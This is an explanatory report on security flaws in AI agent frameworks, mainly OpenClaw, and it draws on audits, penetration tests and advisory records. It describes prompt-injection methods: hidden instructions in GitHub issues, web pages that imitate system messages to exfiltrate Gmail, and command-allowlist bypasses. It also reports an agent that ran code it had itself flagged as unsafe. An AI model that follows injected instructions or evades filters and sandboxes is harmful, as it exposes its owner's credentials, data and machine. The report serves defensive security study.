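# Security weaknesses in AI agent frameworks and whether patching can fix them

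## What an agent framework is, and what it means to patch or redesign one

An AI agent framework is software that runs a language model in a loop, gives it tools and memory, and carries out the actions the model chooses. A chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent's output goes to a program that acts on it, for example by reading a file, running a shell command, filling in a web form or sending a message. To do this on someone's behalf, the framework needs credentials such as passwords, API keys and access tokens, and it tends to keep many of them in one place.

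Developers can fix some of the security flaws in these frameworks by correcting a few lines of code. Other flaws come from how the parts of the system rely on one another, and correcting the lines where the problem appeared doesn't remove the cause. Telling the two kinds apart requires knowing how a request moves through the software.

OpenClaw is a convenient example to follow. It is open source, and people run it on their own computers and talk to it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar services. It appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot and had changed its name twice by the end of January 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that it had more than 200,000 GitHub stars (bookmarks on the code-hosting site) within weeks of the relaunch. Its developers also publish a good deal about what the design assumes can be trusted.

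### One request, from message to command

Suppose the owner asks the agent over Telegram to find the plumber's invoice in this week's mail and file it with the other bills.

An adapter, a component written for that one chat service, picks up the message and checks whether the sender is on an allowlist of permitted senders. The check depends on the accuracy of Telegram's information about the sender and on which detail the adapter treats as the sender's identity. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that most channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and leave the message unprocessed, while a few workplace channels admit anyone who belongs to the workspace. The credential within reach at this point is the bot's own token for the chat service. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that anyone who may message the agent can use its tools, so a colleague admitted to ask about a meeting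 can also ask for files.

The adapter passes the message to the gateway, which accepts connections and moves messages and commands between the other parts. OpenClaw's gateway holds every chat connection, and the owner's apps and other paired devices also connect to it. It authenticates requests, or checks who is making them, using a shared token or password and an identity for each device. New devices need approval, although according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* a direct connection from the same machine can be approved automatically. Authorization, or checking what the requester may do, is much coarser, because any authenticated caller counts as a trusted operator of the whole gateway. The developers offer narrower roles for teammates, but they describe these as guardrails for collaboration and tell anyone with mutually hostile users to run separate gateways.

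Most of the system's secrets are stored in files on the gateway's machine. The inventory in OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* includes the gateway's own token, the chat credentials, the logins for model providers, and tokens for outside tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a widely used standard in which an MCP server offers each tool to the agent.

Next the framework assembles the context, the whole text that the model will read. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, this contains standing instructions, a list of installed skills, and, by default, up to 60,000 characters of workspace files that hold the agent's persona, facts about the user and a long-term memory. The context also includes the conversation so far. Skills are packages of instructions that teach the agent a task, and strangers wrote many of them. Suwansathit and colleagues point out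 that the runtime treats a loaded skill as a trusted source of instructions. The design therefore relies on the good faith of everyone who wrote or influenced any of those files. The context can also contain secrets, such as a password that someone pasted into a saved conversation. The standing instructions include safety rules, but these only guide the model, and the developers tell operators to use other mechanisms for enforcement.

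The framework then sends the text to the model, usually at an outside provider and with the owner's API key. The model returns either a reply to the owner or a tool call, which is a structured request that the framework executes. Here the first call would search the mailbox. The framework adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The context now contains both the owner's request and the invoice, which was written by a plumber or someone posing as one. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists persistence as the last stage, in which the framework saves the exchange and later turns can draw on it. A harmful sentence in an invoice may therefore remain after the task is finished.

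If the model's next tool call is a shell command that moves the invoice into the bills folder, the framework checks the command against a policy before running it. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a command runs only if the general policy, the allowlist of commands and (where the owner has asked for it) a human approval all permit it. On the owner's own machine, however, the default policy requires no allowlist match, and approval prompts are off. The developers call this a deliberate choice for a single trusted operator. An owner who turns the checks on relies on the checker to interpret a command the way the operating system will, and on a person to notice when a request looks odd. Even then, approval does not limit the command's effects, and an approved command can change any file that the account or sandbox permits.

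Finally, OpenClaw runs the command. It can do this in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what running code can reach, and the standard sandbox has no network connection. But OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes the sandbox as optional, and without it the command runs directly on the host with the rights of the account that started the framework. The command can then read everything that account can, including all the secrets already mentioned and, on many machines, SSH keys, cloud logins and browser profiles. OpenClaw's developers advise owners to make the framework's files readable only by their own account. This keeps out other accounts on the machine but doesn't restrict the agent, because its commands run as the owner.

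### The confused deputy

In a conventional program, the code determines what can happen, so an attacker who cannot change the code has to find a mistake in how it handles input. Suwansathit and colleagues describe model output in an agent framework as a control signal, meaning that it determines which operation the machine performs next. People who can influence the text the model reads therefore have some influence over the machine, even without an account on it and possibly without a mistake in its code.

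Computer security researchers call the resulting problem the "confused deputy." *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The system's compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to update the billing file, which ordinary users could not modify. When a user named the billing file as the destination, the compiler overwrote the billing data. The operating system checked the write but allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there.

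A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its rights on their behalf. The lecture slides *Confused Deputy* trace the problem to the compiler using two sources of authority at once, the user's for one directory and the administrator's for the billing file. The episode convinced Hardy that systems need capabilities, which are references to a resource that carry the right to use it. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler an already open debugging file instead of a file name, and a user with no right to the billing file cannot give the compiler a capability for it.

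An agent is a deputy with many more rights and a much vaguer job. If the invoice contains a sentence telling the agent to forward the rest of the mailbox, and the model complies, every check passes, as it did at Tymshare, because the mail service receives a valid token and the process runs under the owner's account. To refuse the request, some component would need its provenance, a record of where it came from. An ordinary tool call includes only an action and its arguments, not which sentence in the context prompted them.

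### How prompt injection differs from a bug

The sentence in the invoice is a prompt injection, which is text in material the model reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) attributes this vulnerability to the way a deployed model's input typically mixes the system's own instructions with untrusted content from outside. Restricting who can message the agent does not remove the vulnerability. OpenClaw's developers warn in *Prompt injection* that an agent with only one permitted sender still reads web pages, emails, attachments and logs, any of which can carry hostile instructions.

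An ordinary bug is code that doesn't do what the programmer intended. If a function accepts a path outside the folder it should be restricted to, the programmer can correct the faulty line and add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. A prompt injection may succeed even though every component works as designed. For example, the mail tool fetches an email containing an attacker's instruction, the framework adds the email to the model's context, the model follows the instruction as it would follow one from its owner, and the tool sends the message specified in the model's call.

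Databases once had a problem that looks similar, in which text typed into a web form could become part of a command. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the data separately. Language models don't separate the two as firmly. OpenClaw wraps outside content in markers that label it as untrusted, but the model may still act on it. Testing also gives less assurance, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction and the same model may respond differently on another run.

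Whether this counts as a flaw in the framework is partly a matter of policy. OpenClaw's developers close reports that demonstrate a prompt injection without bypassing a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. This is reasonable given their stated approach, which is to assume that attackers can manipulate the model and to rely on the rest of the design to limit the damage. But a default installation runs commands on the host without asking and outside any sandbox. An attacker may therefore have nothing to bypass, and an owner could lose a mailbox to an attack that doesn't qualify as a vulnerability under this policy.

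### Patch, shared component or redesign

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone do what a system's security rules forbid. An advisory is a published notice that describes a vulnerability, the software versions it affects and its fix. A CVE is an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, which lets people confirm they are discussing the same one. A severity score, usually from 0 to 10, is an estimate based on how easily an attacker could use the vulnerability and how much harm that would cause.

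Advisories can be very short. GitLab's *OpenClaw Exposes Credentials Embedded in baseUrl Fields via config.get and channels.status* (2026) contains little more than an identifier, a date, a link to a code change and one sentence about the flaw. The flaw let callers with read-only access to the gateway see credentials embedded in certain URL fields.

A notice like this doesn't show whether the repair went deep enough. To judge that, one has to state the security invariant, a property that must hold on every path through a program, such as "this program never writes a file outside this folder", and then work out what changes would restore it.

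A patch is a change to existing code that removes a reported flaw and leaves the design as it was. It works when every route to the forbidden action runs through the faulty code.

The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it will fix a weakness permanently. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a guard meant to stop the model from changing sensitive settings. The developers kept the list of protected settings by hand, and it fell behind as the software gained new ones. Adding the missing entries would help until the next new setting was introduced. Refusing every change except those on a short permitted list would also cover future settings, provided that all of the model's changes go through the guard. Both repairs might take a few lines in the same place, but only the second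 restores the invariant permanently.

Other invariants depend on many separate pieces of code. Suppose an office building has a dozen entrances, and the guard at each one keeps a separate list of staff. When an employee leaves, someone has to cross the name off all twelve lists. If the ex-employee gets back in, correcting the list at that door leaves the other eleven unchanged. The building needs a badge system shared by all the entrances. Suwansathit and colleagues see a similar layout in OpenClaw, where individual layers and call sites (the places in the code that invoke an operation) each make their own trust checks. They argue that repairs to one layer do little against attacks that combine several.

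A new component that all paths share helps in such a case. OpenClaw has one for files, a library that confines file access to a set folder and also unpacks archives, so each tool doesn't need its own check. The GitLab advisory suggests where another might belong, since its title names two gateway functions that exposed the same kind of secret. Masking the secret in both functions closes two routes, but masking it in all outgoing data would also cover functions added later. A shared component carries some risk because a mistake in it affects every caller. A single fix also reaches every caller, but only if the developers have moved all the old code to the component.

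Stricter checks can't remove some flaws, because the system is doing something it has permission to do. These are design flaws, weaknesses that follow from how a system's parts trust one another and not from a mistake in one place. Fixing one takes a redesign, which is a change to which parts trust one another, where the system enforces decisions, or what the agent can do. For example, if an office assistant both opens the post and signs the cheques, a well-forged letter will eventually get money out of the firm, however good the locks are. The firm can take away the chequebook, or have one person open the post and another sign. Similarly, redesigning an agent means removing an ability or separating two abilities that are dangerous together.

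OpenClaw's developers suggest a version of the second option, in which a reader agent with no tools summarizes untrusted material for a main agent that does have tools. A hostile invoice can still mislead the reader agent, but that agent cannot run commands or forward mail. The separation is incomplete because the attacker can influence the summary. OpenClaw's agents can also message one another freely by default, so the owner has to restrict that channel too. And because the main agent no longer sees the original, it may miss details that the summary leaves out, such as a payment date.

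## Audits and penetration tests: how they are done and what they found

A security audit is an organized search for weaknesses in a system, mostly by reading its code and settings. A penetration test is an attack on the system with its owner's permission. Serious security assessments of agents usually combine the two, and the results depend heavily on choices the auditors make before they start.

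### The steps of an audit

The auditors first agree with the owner on a scope, which sets out the parts of the system they will examine and the attackers they will consider. They describe each type of attacker, or threat actor, by the access they start with. In 2025 IBM Research tested an assistant that works on GitHub, a site where developers store code and discuss bugs. For this test, Eykholt and colleagues considered a "contributor", who can read a project's code and open an issue (a bug report or request), and an "owner", who can also change the code. The scope can also exclude some attacks. IBM's second test concerned a product that let users build their own agents, and the team decided that a user's ability to build a malicious agent would not count as a flaw in the platform.

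Next the auditors map the trust boundaries, the places where data crosses between parts of the system that different people control. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the security firm did this for Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI assistant. Perplexity hired the firm to test Comet before launch, and the work took place in April 2025. The auditors treated the user's computer, with its cookies and browsing data, as one zone and Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions, as the other. They then worked out what data each of the assistant's tools could carry between the two zones. They used this to choose where to attack, because a hostile web page might use the same tools to take private data out of any account the user was logged in to.

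Auditors then read the source code. In *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* (2025), independent researcher Christopher Lusk calls the most productive technique "consistency auditing". For every security check in the code, the auditor finds all the other routes by which the same data can enter and looks for the same check there. Most of the bugs Lusk found were checks missing from one of these other routes. Auditors also run automated scanners, which compare code with known patterns, such as a string that looks like a password or a library version with a published flaw. Scanners can cover a large codebase in minutes, but a missing check often leaves no pattern for them to match.

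Testers attack a running system to learn what they can't determine from reading the code, such as whether another layer would have blocked the request. IBM's testers attacked an isolated copy of the GitHub assistant to avoid disrupting the real service. Findings then need to be confirmed. Lusk reproduced each one at least three times and built a demonstration that the maintainers could run themselves.

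The auditors report confirmed flaws privately so that the developers have time to repair them before attackers find out. The developers then sort the reports themselves. OpenClaw's *Security Triage* lets maintainers close a report only if it duplicates another, isn't true of the shipped software, falls outside the security policy, or concerns a flaw that they fixed before releasing any affected version. A fix in the development version isn't enough to close a report while the latest release still has the flaw. The last step is a retest of the repaired system, though neither IBM nor Trail of Bits describes one.

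In a white-box audit, the auditors can see the source code and design documents, while in a black-box test they see only what an outside attacker would. IBM's team had the GitHub assistant's code and a diagram of its infrastructure. They report that this sped up the work but wasn't necessary, because a determined attacker could have inferred much the same information from the outside. White-box access is most useful for finding missing checks, while black-box testing gives better evidence that an outsider could get past the system's defenses, including those that aren't in the code.

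### What is different about auditing an agent

An ordinary penetration tester looks for input that makes the code behave incorrectly. A prompt injection can succeed even when the code runs correctly, so an agent's auditors have to treat everything the model reads as a possible means of attack.

Trail of Bits built several attacks on Comet in which the user asked the assistant to summarize a web page and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. Some pages presented their instructions as part of a security check. Others imitated system messages or messages from the user, or claimed to explain how to summarize the page. The attacks also depended on chains of ordinary actions, in which the assistant visited an address from the page, reached the user's mailbox, and passed along the contents as if they were part of the page. A browser assistant has to visit links and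 send text to websites, so a tester who checked each action separately would have found nothing wrong.

The assumption that the assistant could tell a web page's text from its user's instructions proved wrong. Trail of Bits recommends giving system instructions, user input and outside content different levels of trust, and removing any ability the agent doesn't need. Perplexity's security lead said the audit helped the company find and close the gaps before launch.

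An audit can miss a vulnerability because of small differences in the attack text. One attack on Comet worked with a text that contained three accidental misspellings. When the auditors corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the message as fraudulent and ignored it. If they had tested only the corrected version, they might have concluded that Comet could resist this kind of attack.

Models also vary from run to run, so an attack that fails once may succeed when repeated. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, measured this effect on an agent using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports the results for five harmful tasks, including running a malicious script and emailing a login code to a stranger. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each attack and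 80% with 25.

Repeating an attack matters most when it rarely works. If an attack succeeds on one try in twenty, a single test will miss it 95% of the time, but an attacker with 25 independent tries will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. CAISI's figures also suggest that some attacks kept failing when repeated. If every attack had had a 57% chance on each independent try, nearly all of them would have succeeded within 25 tries. CAISI also recommends looking at results task by task, since an average can hide a task that is both highly damaging and often successful, such as running the malicious script.

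Tailoring the attack made a larger difference than repeating it. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks not used in development. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The model they tested is now old, so these percentages don't describe current models. Tailored attacks still matter, because a test that uses only published attacks mostly measures whether the developers have seen those attacks.

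Official guidance was still at an early stage in January 2026, when a Federal Register notice (2026) asked the public for case studies and recommendations to inform CAISI's work on assessing agent security.

### IBM's tests of two proprietary agents

Most published research on agent security covers open-source software. Commercial products might be more secure, since companies have stricter coding standards and more to lose. IBM's two tests are useful because the testers had inside access to commercial products.

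The GitHub assistant helps developers find and fix bugs. When a developer adds a special tag to an issue, the assistant receives the issue's text, its comments, and a copy of the repository (the project's code). One or more agents look for the faulty code and propose a fix. A judge (either a majority vote or another language model) picks a proposal, and the assistant posts it as a comment. Another tag prompts agents to write the code change as well, which a person can review and merge.

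Contributors are the more worrying attackers, because anyone can contribute to a public project. They can't start the assistant themselves, but they can write an issue and wait for an owner to tag it in good faith.

Eykholt and colleagues found that the assistant compared the error messages in an issue with the code instead of trying to reproduce the bug. When the two disagreed, it often treated the issue as correct. An attacker could therefore invent an error and instruct the assistant to edit its working copy until the code matched the invented error. These edits didn't reach the real repository, but they influenced the fix the assistant recommended to the owner, and an attacker might use this to get a new vulnerability into the project. The assistant also posted detailed comments when an injection failed, so attackers could practice on their own repositories until an injection worked.

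The assistant could also run a limited set of shell commands. Its developers had built an allowlist from the commands it used most in benchmark tests, leaving out those they considered dangerous and banning certain options of the rest. Two of the allowed commands, everyday utilities for searching files and editing text, have little-known features that can start other programs. The developers had banned one of these features but missed others, which an attacker could use to run arbitrary commands on the machine that hosted the assistant. A contributor could do this just by writing an issue.

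Good isolation would have limited the damage. The assistant ran in a container, which is meant to restrict the files and network a program can see. But this container could connect freely to the outside, which let the testers control it from their own server. It also had access to internal resources, including cloud storage with copies of the repositories that used the service. An attack that began with one project's bug report could therefore expose the code of others.

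The second product was a platform where users could assemble chatbot agents from ready-made tools and publish them. The assumed attacker was a user with a legitimate account who tries to reach beyond their own agent. The platform had a Python interpreter and a feature for writing custom tools, and both ran code on the company's servers with almost no restrictions. The developers thought of the platform as a playground and assumed that users would add safeguards before putting an agent into production. That assumption doesn't protect the company's servers or other users from such an attacker, though it may be fair to make users responsible for securing their own agents.

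When the testers asked the agent for code that would let them control the container from outside, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The custom tool feature had a debugging screen where users could run their own code without going through the model, so any safety training in the model was irrelevant.

Inside the container, the testers found certificates, the addresses of internal services and other system data that could help an intruder get further. There was no limit on outgoing connections and little filtering of requests to the operating system. Files remained in storage after a container finished, and later containers could read them, so one user might see another's files.

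### Three defenses and IBM's answers

After the tests, IBM asked the developers what protections they had relied on.

The GitHub team's first answer was that owners who tag an issue "are consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent." Eykholt and colleagues reply that owners may not see what they are consenting to. GitHub issues use a markup language that can keep some text off the displayed page. The testers hid their instructions this way, so the owner saw a normal bug report while the assistant read the raw text, including the instructions. Showing owners the raw text would be an easy patch for this trick, but they would still have to predict from a bug report everything an agent might do after reading it, which few people could do.

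The developers' second defense was to match commands against lists of permitted and forbidden ones. IBM argues that matching text is a poor way to predict what a command will do. The filter also skipped the forbidden list whenever a command matched the permitted list, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one. The developers could patch that mistake and ban the features they had missed. But they wanted the assistant only to inspect code, and to guarantee that with a filter, they would need to know every feature of every permitted program. Replacing the general terminal with narrow functions for reading and searching files would be more reliable, and the assistant already had some functions for browsing files.

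Finally, the developers had relied on their existing cloud security, which had served well for other applications. Its monitoring looked for suspicious activity from outside, so it didn't flag the agent's actions, which came from a trusted internal service. Eykholt and colleagues compare such an agent to an insider whom an outsider can control. Unlike an ordinary web application, which performs a fixed set of operations, the agent wrote new code in response to what strangers sent it, so it was no longer safe to assume that attacks would come from outside.

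IBM recommends running agent code in a tightly restricted sandbox that can reach only approved network addresses. It also recommends basing access on the user, the repository and the current task, which would have stopped a job for one project from reaching other projects' code. Most developers aren't experts in these measures, so the researchers would like ready-made sandboxes that a team can add with a simple call. They reported the flaws promptly but don't describe what the two teams changed.

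The tests covered only two products and date from 2025. They still give reason to doubt that formal review processes will catch these weaknesses, because the faulty command filter was itself a carefully designed security feature.

### IBM's review of OpenClaw

In February 2026 the same researchers examined OpenClaw's code and design to see whether agents had improved. They found many more defenses than in the products they had tested the year before, including allowlists at almost every level. But with so many allowlists, an owner can easily write a policy that doesn't do what they meant, because rules can apply to the whole installation, an agent, a session or a tool, with complicated priorities among them. An automated check won't detect the mistake, because the policy is valid and only the owner knows what it was for.

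The review separates three sources of weakness. One is implementation bugs, and its example is CVE-2026-25253, which let an attacker take over an installation after the owner clicked a link. According to centminmod's GitHub guide, *Explain OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot/Clawdbot)*, OpenClaw's control page accepted a gateway address from the link and sent the owner's stored token to that address. The developers fixed the bug by making the page ask for confirmation before connecting to a new gateway.

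Another source is design oversights. IBM's team, for example, discovered a container leak that an attacker could use to make the service unavailable. The third is the agent's power to act as its user. By default, OpenClaw runs with its owner's rights and outside a sandbox, so the agent can reach its own configuration and program files. A prompt injection could in theory get it to turn off its security features one by one. If the owner has allowed administrator commands without a password, the agent could also change the machine's passwords.

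Eykholt and colleagues call this last weakness "an intrinsic byproduct of the agent's power to act as the user." "Intrinsic" is accurate for the default setup but a little strong for agents in general, because a developer could put the configuration under a different account or run the main session in a sandbox. Either change would remove some of what people like about OpenClaw, such as being able to ask it to update itself. Correcting a faulty line of code would not fix the weakness, which requires a redesign.

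### The scan with 512 findings

The most widely repeated number about OpenClaw's security comes from an automated audit. In January 2026, when the software was still called Clawdbot, someone filed a public report from the Argus Security Platform that listed 512 findings, eight of them critical. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* described these as "a full 512 vulnerabilities", with no breakdown.

Argus had combined four scanners with an analysis by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The guide by centminmod breaks down most of the total:

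| Scanner | Findings | What they mostly were |
|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 255 | Test data and random identifiers that resembled API keys |
| Semgrep | 190 | Standard code patterns flagged without context |
| Trivy | 20 | Known flaws in outside libraries |
| TruffleHog | 8 | Possible secrets, none confirmed |

These add up to 473, and the guide doesn't assign the remaining 39 to a scanner. About half of the headline number came from one tool that searches for strings resembling keys. Adding more test files with such strings would have raised the count without making anyone less safe.

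centminmod checked the eight critical claims against the source code and judged four to be false. One of the false claims was that two processes could refresh a login token at the same time, but the code already had a lock to prevent this. Three others were accurate descriptions of deliberate choices, and the last concerned a check that is on by default but that developers can switch off for testing. OpenClaw's maintainer had closed the report, replying that some items were "accurate but by design" and others incorrect or overstated.

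One of the three deliberate choices still creates a security risk. OpenClaw stores login tokens unencrypted, in files that only the owner's account can read. Many command-line programs do this, and for most of them it is reasonable. But OpenClaw's agent runs as the owner, so file permissions don't stop a hijacked agent from reading the tokens. The scan found an important problem but misclassified it as a coding error, which a patch could fix. The problem results from giving the agent the owner's rights.

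The scan also missed the one-click takeover flaw, which affected every version up to that of January 28 and was not among the scan's eight critical claims. Finding it would have raised the count by only one, even though it gave an attacker control of the whole installation.

An audit presented as human work can also be unreliable. In an article that month, Saad Khalid claimed to have found eight critical flaws through a "Complete White Box Penetration Test". According to the same guide, none was exploitable as described, and five of the claims were wrong. The two audits did turn up three places where an extra layer of protection would help, and the developers soon added one of these protections, a block on dangerous environment variables.

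The guide warrants some caution. Its author compiled it from summaries by several AI models, two of which had accepted false claims from the scan, and settled disagreements by reading code. It reports no live attacks of its own. Some of its rebuttals also depend on other defenses working. For example, it calls one of Khalid's claims overstated partly because changing the configuration requires authentication. But its list of official advisories includes a flaw, fixed in January, that let programs on the same machine change the configuration without authenticating.

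Automated tools can find real vulnerabilities, so automation doesn't explain why the Argus count was useless. AISLE, a company that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities, reported in 2026 that it was responsible for about one in five of OpenClaw's published advisories, including ten of high severity or above, all of which the maintainers had accepted. But many other reports have to be sorted out and rejected. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, writes in OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* (2026) that of the 109 reports labeled critical at the end of April, the maintainers had published 14 and closed 95 as invalid. They applied their own policy on what counts as valid, so 95 is not a neutral measure of error, but it does suggest that a reporter's severity label means little until someone has reproduced the attack.

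### A threat model on paper

Some audits involve no attack. MAESTRO is a method for listing the threats to an AI agent in seven layers, from the underlying model, through data, framework and infrastructure, to the plugins and skills that outsiders supply. Huang (2026), in *OpenClaw Threat Model*, applied it to OpenClaw's code. Huang rated the severity of each threat, identified the relevant files and listed mitigations.

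This is a good way to avoid forgetting something. It can also reveal missing safety work, which no scanner would report. For example, Huang notes that OpenClaw had no system for detecting unusual behavior by the agent and no regular safety evaluations.

The mitigations Huang lists are less reliable. Some describe what the code does and others what it should do, and Huang didn't test any of them by attacking them. For example, the list treats the gateway's default of accepting connections only from the same machine as a protection against exposure to the network. The one-click attack got around this by using the owner's browser, which was on the same machine, to make the connection. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report*, a review of flaws disclosed up to March 2026, says the underlying mistake was that the gateway treated local access as proof of identity.

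Trail of Bits also began with a threat model, but used it to choose what to attack. That seems the better use of one.

### One auditor and nine frameworks

Lusk's audit is unusual in showing what happened to a set of reports after they were filed. The post is dated April 2025, which must be wrong because it covers OpenClaw, which didn't appear until that November. It was probably written in 2026.

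Over about a month, Lusk filed 18 advisories against the nine frameworks. When the post was written, developers had accepted and patched six and closed or disputed two, and seven were still under private disclosure. The post doesn't account for the other three. OpenClaw's team accepted and patched three advisories within hours. LangGraph's developers closed a report because the behavior was by design. Lusk disagreed at first but later came to understand their reasoning.

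Several of the frameworks had the same weakness. Many of them let the user design an agent in a visual editor or form that blocks unsafe choices, but the engine that runs the agent doesn't always repeat the check. Anyone who sends a request directly to the engine can then do what the editor blocks, and a model acting on an injected instruction might be able to as well. Web developers learned long ago not to rely on checks in the browser. Here too, the engine should enforce the rule, because every request has to pass through it.

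Lusk found no vulnerabilities in two frameworks, CrewAI and IronClaw. IronClaw reimplements OpenClaw's architecture in the programming language Rust, and Lusk attributes its result largely to the language. Rust may be part of the reason, but programmers can forget an authorization check in any language. Lusk, who was fairly new to security research and reviewed nine codebases in a month, could also have missed something.

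In a side experiment, Lusk tested LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to collections of documents. One document contained instructions about which tool the agent should use. When one of the framework's standard components gave the agent the raw text of the documents, the agent chose the wrong tool in 50 to 83% of runs. When another standard component summarized the documents first, the planted text had no measurable effect. Lusk tried this with only one local model, so it is weak evidence that summaries are safe in general. LlamaIndex's policy excludes prompt injection, so the result never became an advisory, and someone who read only the advisories wouldn't know that the choice of component made this difference.

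### What audits cannot show

A code audit doesn't show whether a particular installation is safe, and CertiK considers careless setup at least as dangerous as flaws in OpenClaw's code. OpenClaw's "security audit" command looks for setup problems by checking settings and file permissions, but it doesn't search OpenClaw's source code for vulnerabilities. *Security audit command reference*, a page from centminmod's guide, estimates that the command catches about 6 of 37 documented issues. An owner could get a clean result while running a version with a serious known flaw.

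Auditors also can't settle what the software is supposed to allow. In a 2026 study of coding agents, described by IT Brief New Zealand, Alex Plaskett of the security firm NCC Group tries to distinguish acceptable behavior from security problems. A command that is normal in a trusted project may be a serious problem if the agent runs it before the developer has said they trust the project. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether to report the same behavior.

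A failed attack does not prove that an agent is secure, because an attacker can always reword a prompt injection and no set of tests covers every version. Even a single fixed text that fails 25 times in a row could still work about one time in nine, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a public competition hosted by the firm Gray Swan, more than 400 people tried to write injections that worked against 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that they made over 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack on every model.

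## The advisory record of one framework: 470 reports against OpenClaw

Unlike an audit, which covers what a small team can examine in a few weeks, an advisory record collects reports from anyone who looks. OpenClaw's grew to 470 advisories between January 31 and April 15, 2026. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University sorted these by the component at fault and by the stage of an attack at which each flaw would be useful. For some flaws, they also compared the code before and after the repair. That comparison is the best part of the study, because a repair often shows what the developers had assumed.

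### What the advisories cover

OpenClaw had 73 advisories by February 16. It gained another 150 in the last twelve days of February and 247 more between the start of March and April 15. The third wave was the largest, but it also lasted the longest. The daily rate was about four advisories in the first wave, twelve in the second and five in the third. The developers were still merging repairs from the first wave when the rate peaked in late February.

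Suwansathit and colleagues call the first wave a coordinated audit, but this is doubtful. AISLE reported in mid-February that its AI system was the largest single source, having found 15 of the 73, so several other parties must have found the rest.

Steinberger, writing for OpenClaw, counts 1,309 reports by April 30, far more than the study's 470. By then the maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Outsiders can normally see only the published reports, so those in the study had almost certainly already met the maintainers' own definition of a vulnerability.

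The table gives the counts for the full set and for a smaller set of 190 that the researchers had collected in February.

| Component | February set | Full set | Share of full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel inputs (the chat adapters) | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch (files, browser, processes) | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary (the sandbox) | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
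| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also has the largest number of serious flaws, with 7 critical and 47 high-severity advisories. This is unsurprising because every other part connects through it.

The study's explanations of root causes mostly use the February set, which is about 40% of the record, even where the text refers to all 470 reports. The February set also has a different mix of advisories. The command policy was its largest category, at 24%, but that share had fallen to 16% by April, even though the number of advisories about it had grown. Some of that shift probably reflects which parts of the framework people were examining.

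For the second part of their classification, Suwansathit and colleagues adapted MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Their version divides an attack into six stages, in which the attacker gets material into the system, manipulates the model's context, triggers actions, obtains credentials, gains further rights and does the final damage. They added the context manipulation stage, which comes before any of OpenClaw's checks.

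Only 11 advisories concern the model's context, which seems very few for the weakness that most distinguishes agents from other software. This is largely because of the maintainers' security policy. An early published version excluded all prompt injection attacks, and the current one still excludes those that bypass no other control. The attacks that became advisories mostly involve text that the developers had treated as harmless information, such as a Slack channel's description or a folder's name, and had passed to the model where it could be mistaken for an instruction.

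A good part of the record has little to do with language models. In the February set, 30 advisories concern files and processes. Some code checked whether a path was inside the permitted folder before resolving links in the path. Other code checked the size of an input only after allocating memory for it. Developers have made these mistakes for decades, and moving the check to the right place fixes them.

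### Judging a command by its text

OpenClaw's command allowlist is meant to let an owner permit only some commands. To apply it, the framework has to determine from a line of text which program will run and what it will do. The developers assumed that parsing the text would be enough.

Between February 22 and 24 they repaired three bypasses, each of which broke that assumption differently. In one, the operating system's shell joined pieces of text that OpenClaw's parser had read separately, so a command that looked harmless could contain a second one. In another, if the owner approved a program that bundles many small utilities for one purpose, OpenClaw saved the approval for the whole bundle, including utilities that can run anything. In the last, the policy prohibited certain options for otherwise safe programs but checked only for their full names, and many programs also accept shortened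 ones.

People reported these as separate bugs, and the developers fixed them separately. OpenClaw now rejects any command containing the kind of line break that the parser misread. A new module identifies which utility in a bundled program will run, and blocks the command if it can't identify it. Another function expands shortened options before checking them and rejects any that are unknown or ambiguous.

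These are good patches, partly because all three reject anything they can't interpret. But the filter still has to predict the behavior of software that other people wrote, and another program with an unusual feature may get past it. IBM's testers had bypassed a commercial agent's filter for much the same reason. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest going further and running permitted programs directly, without a shell. This would fix the problem of joined text but not the other two, because bundled utilities and shortened options are features of the programs themselves.

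The maintainers don't really dispute the general point. In OpenClaw's trust model, they call command approvals "guardrails for operator intent" and tell owners to use sandboxing and separate machines when they need a strong boundary.

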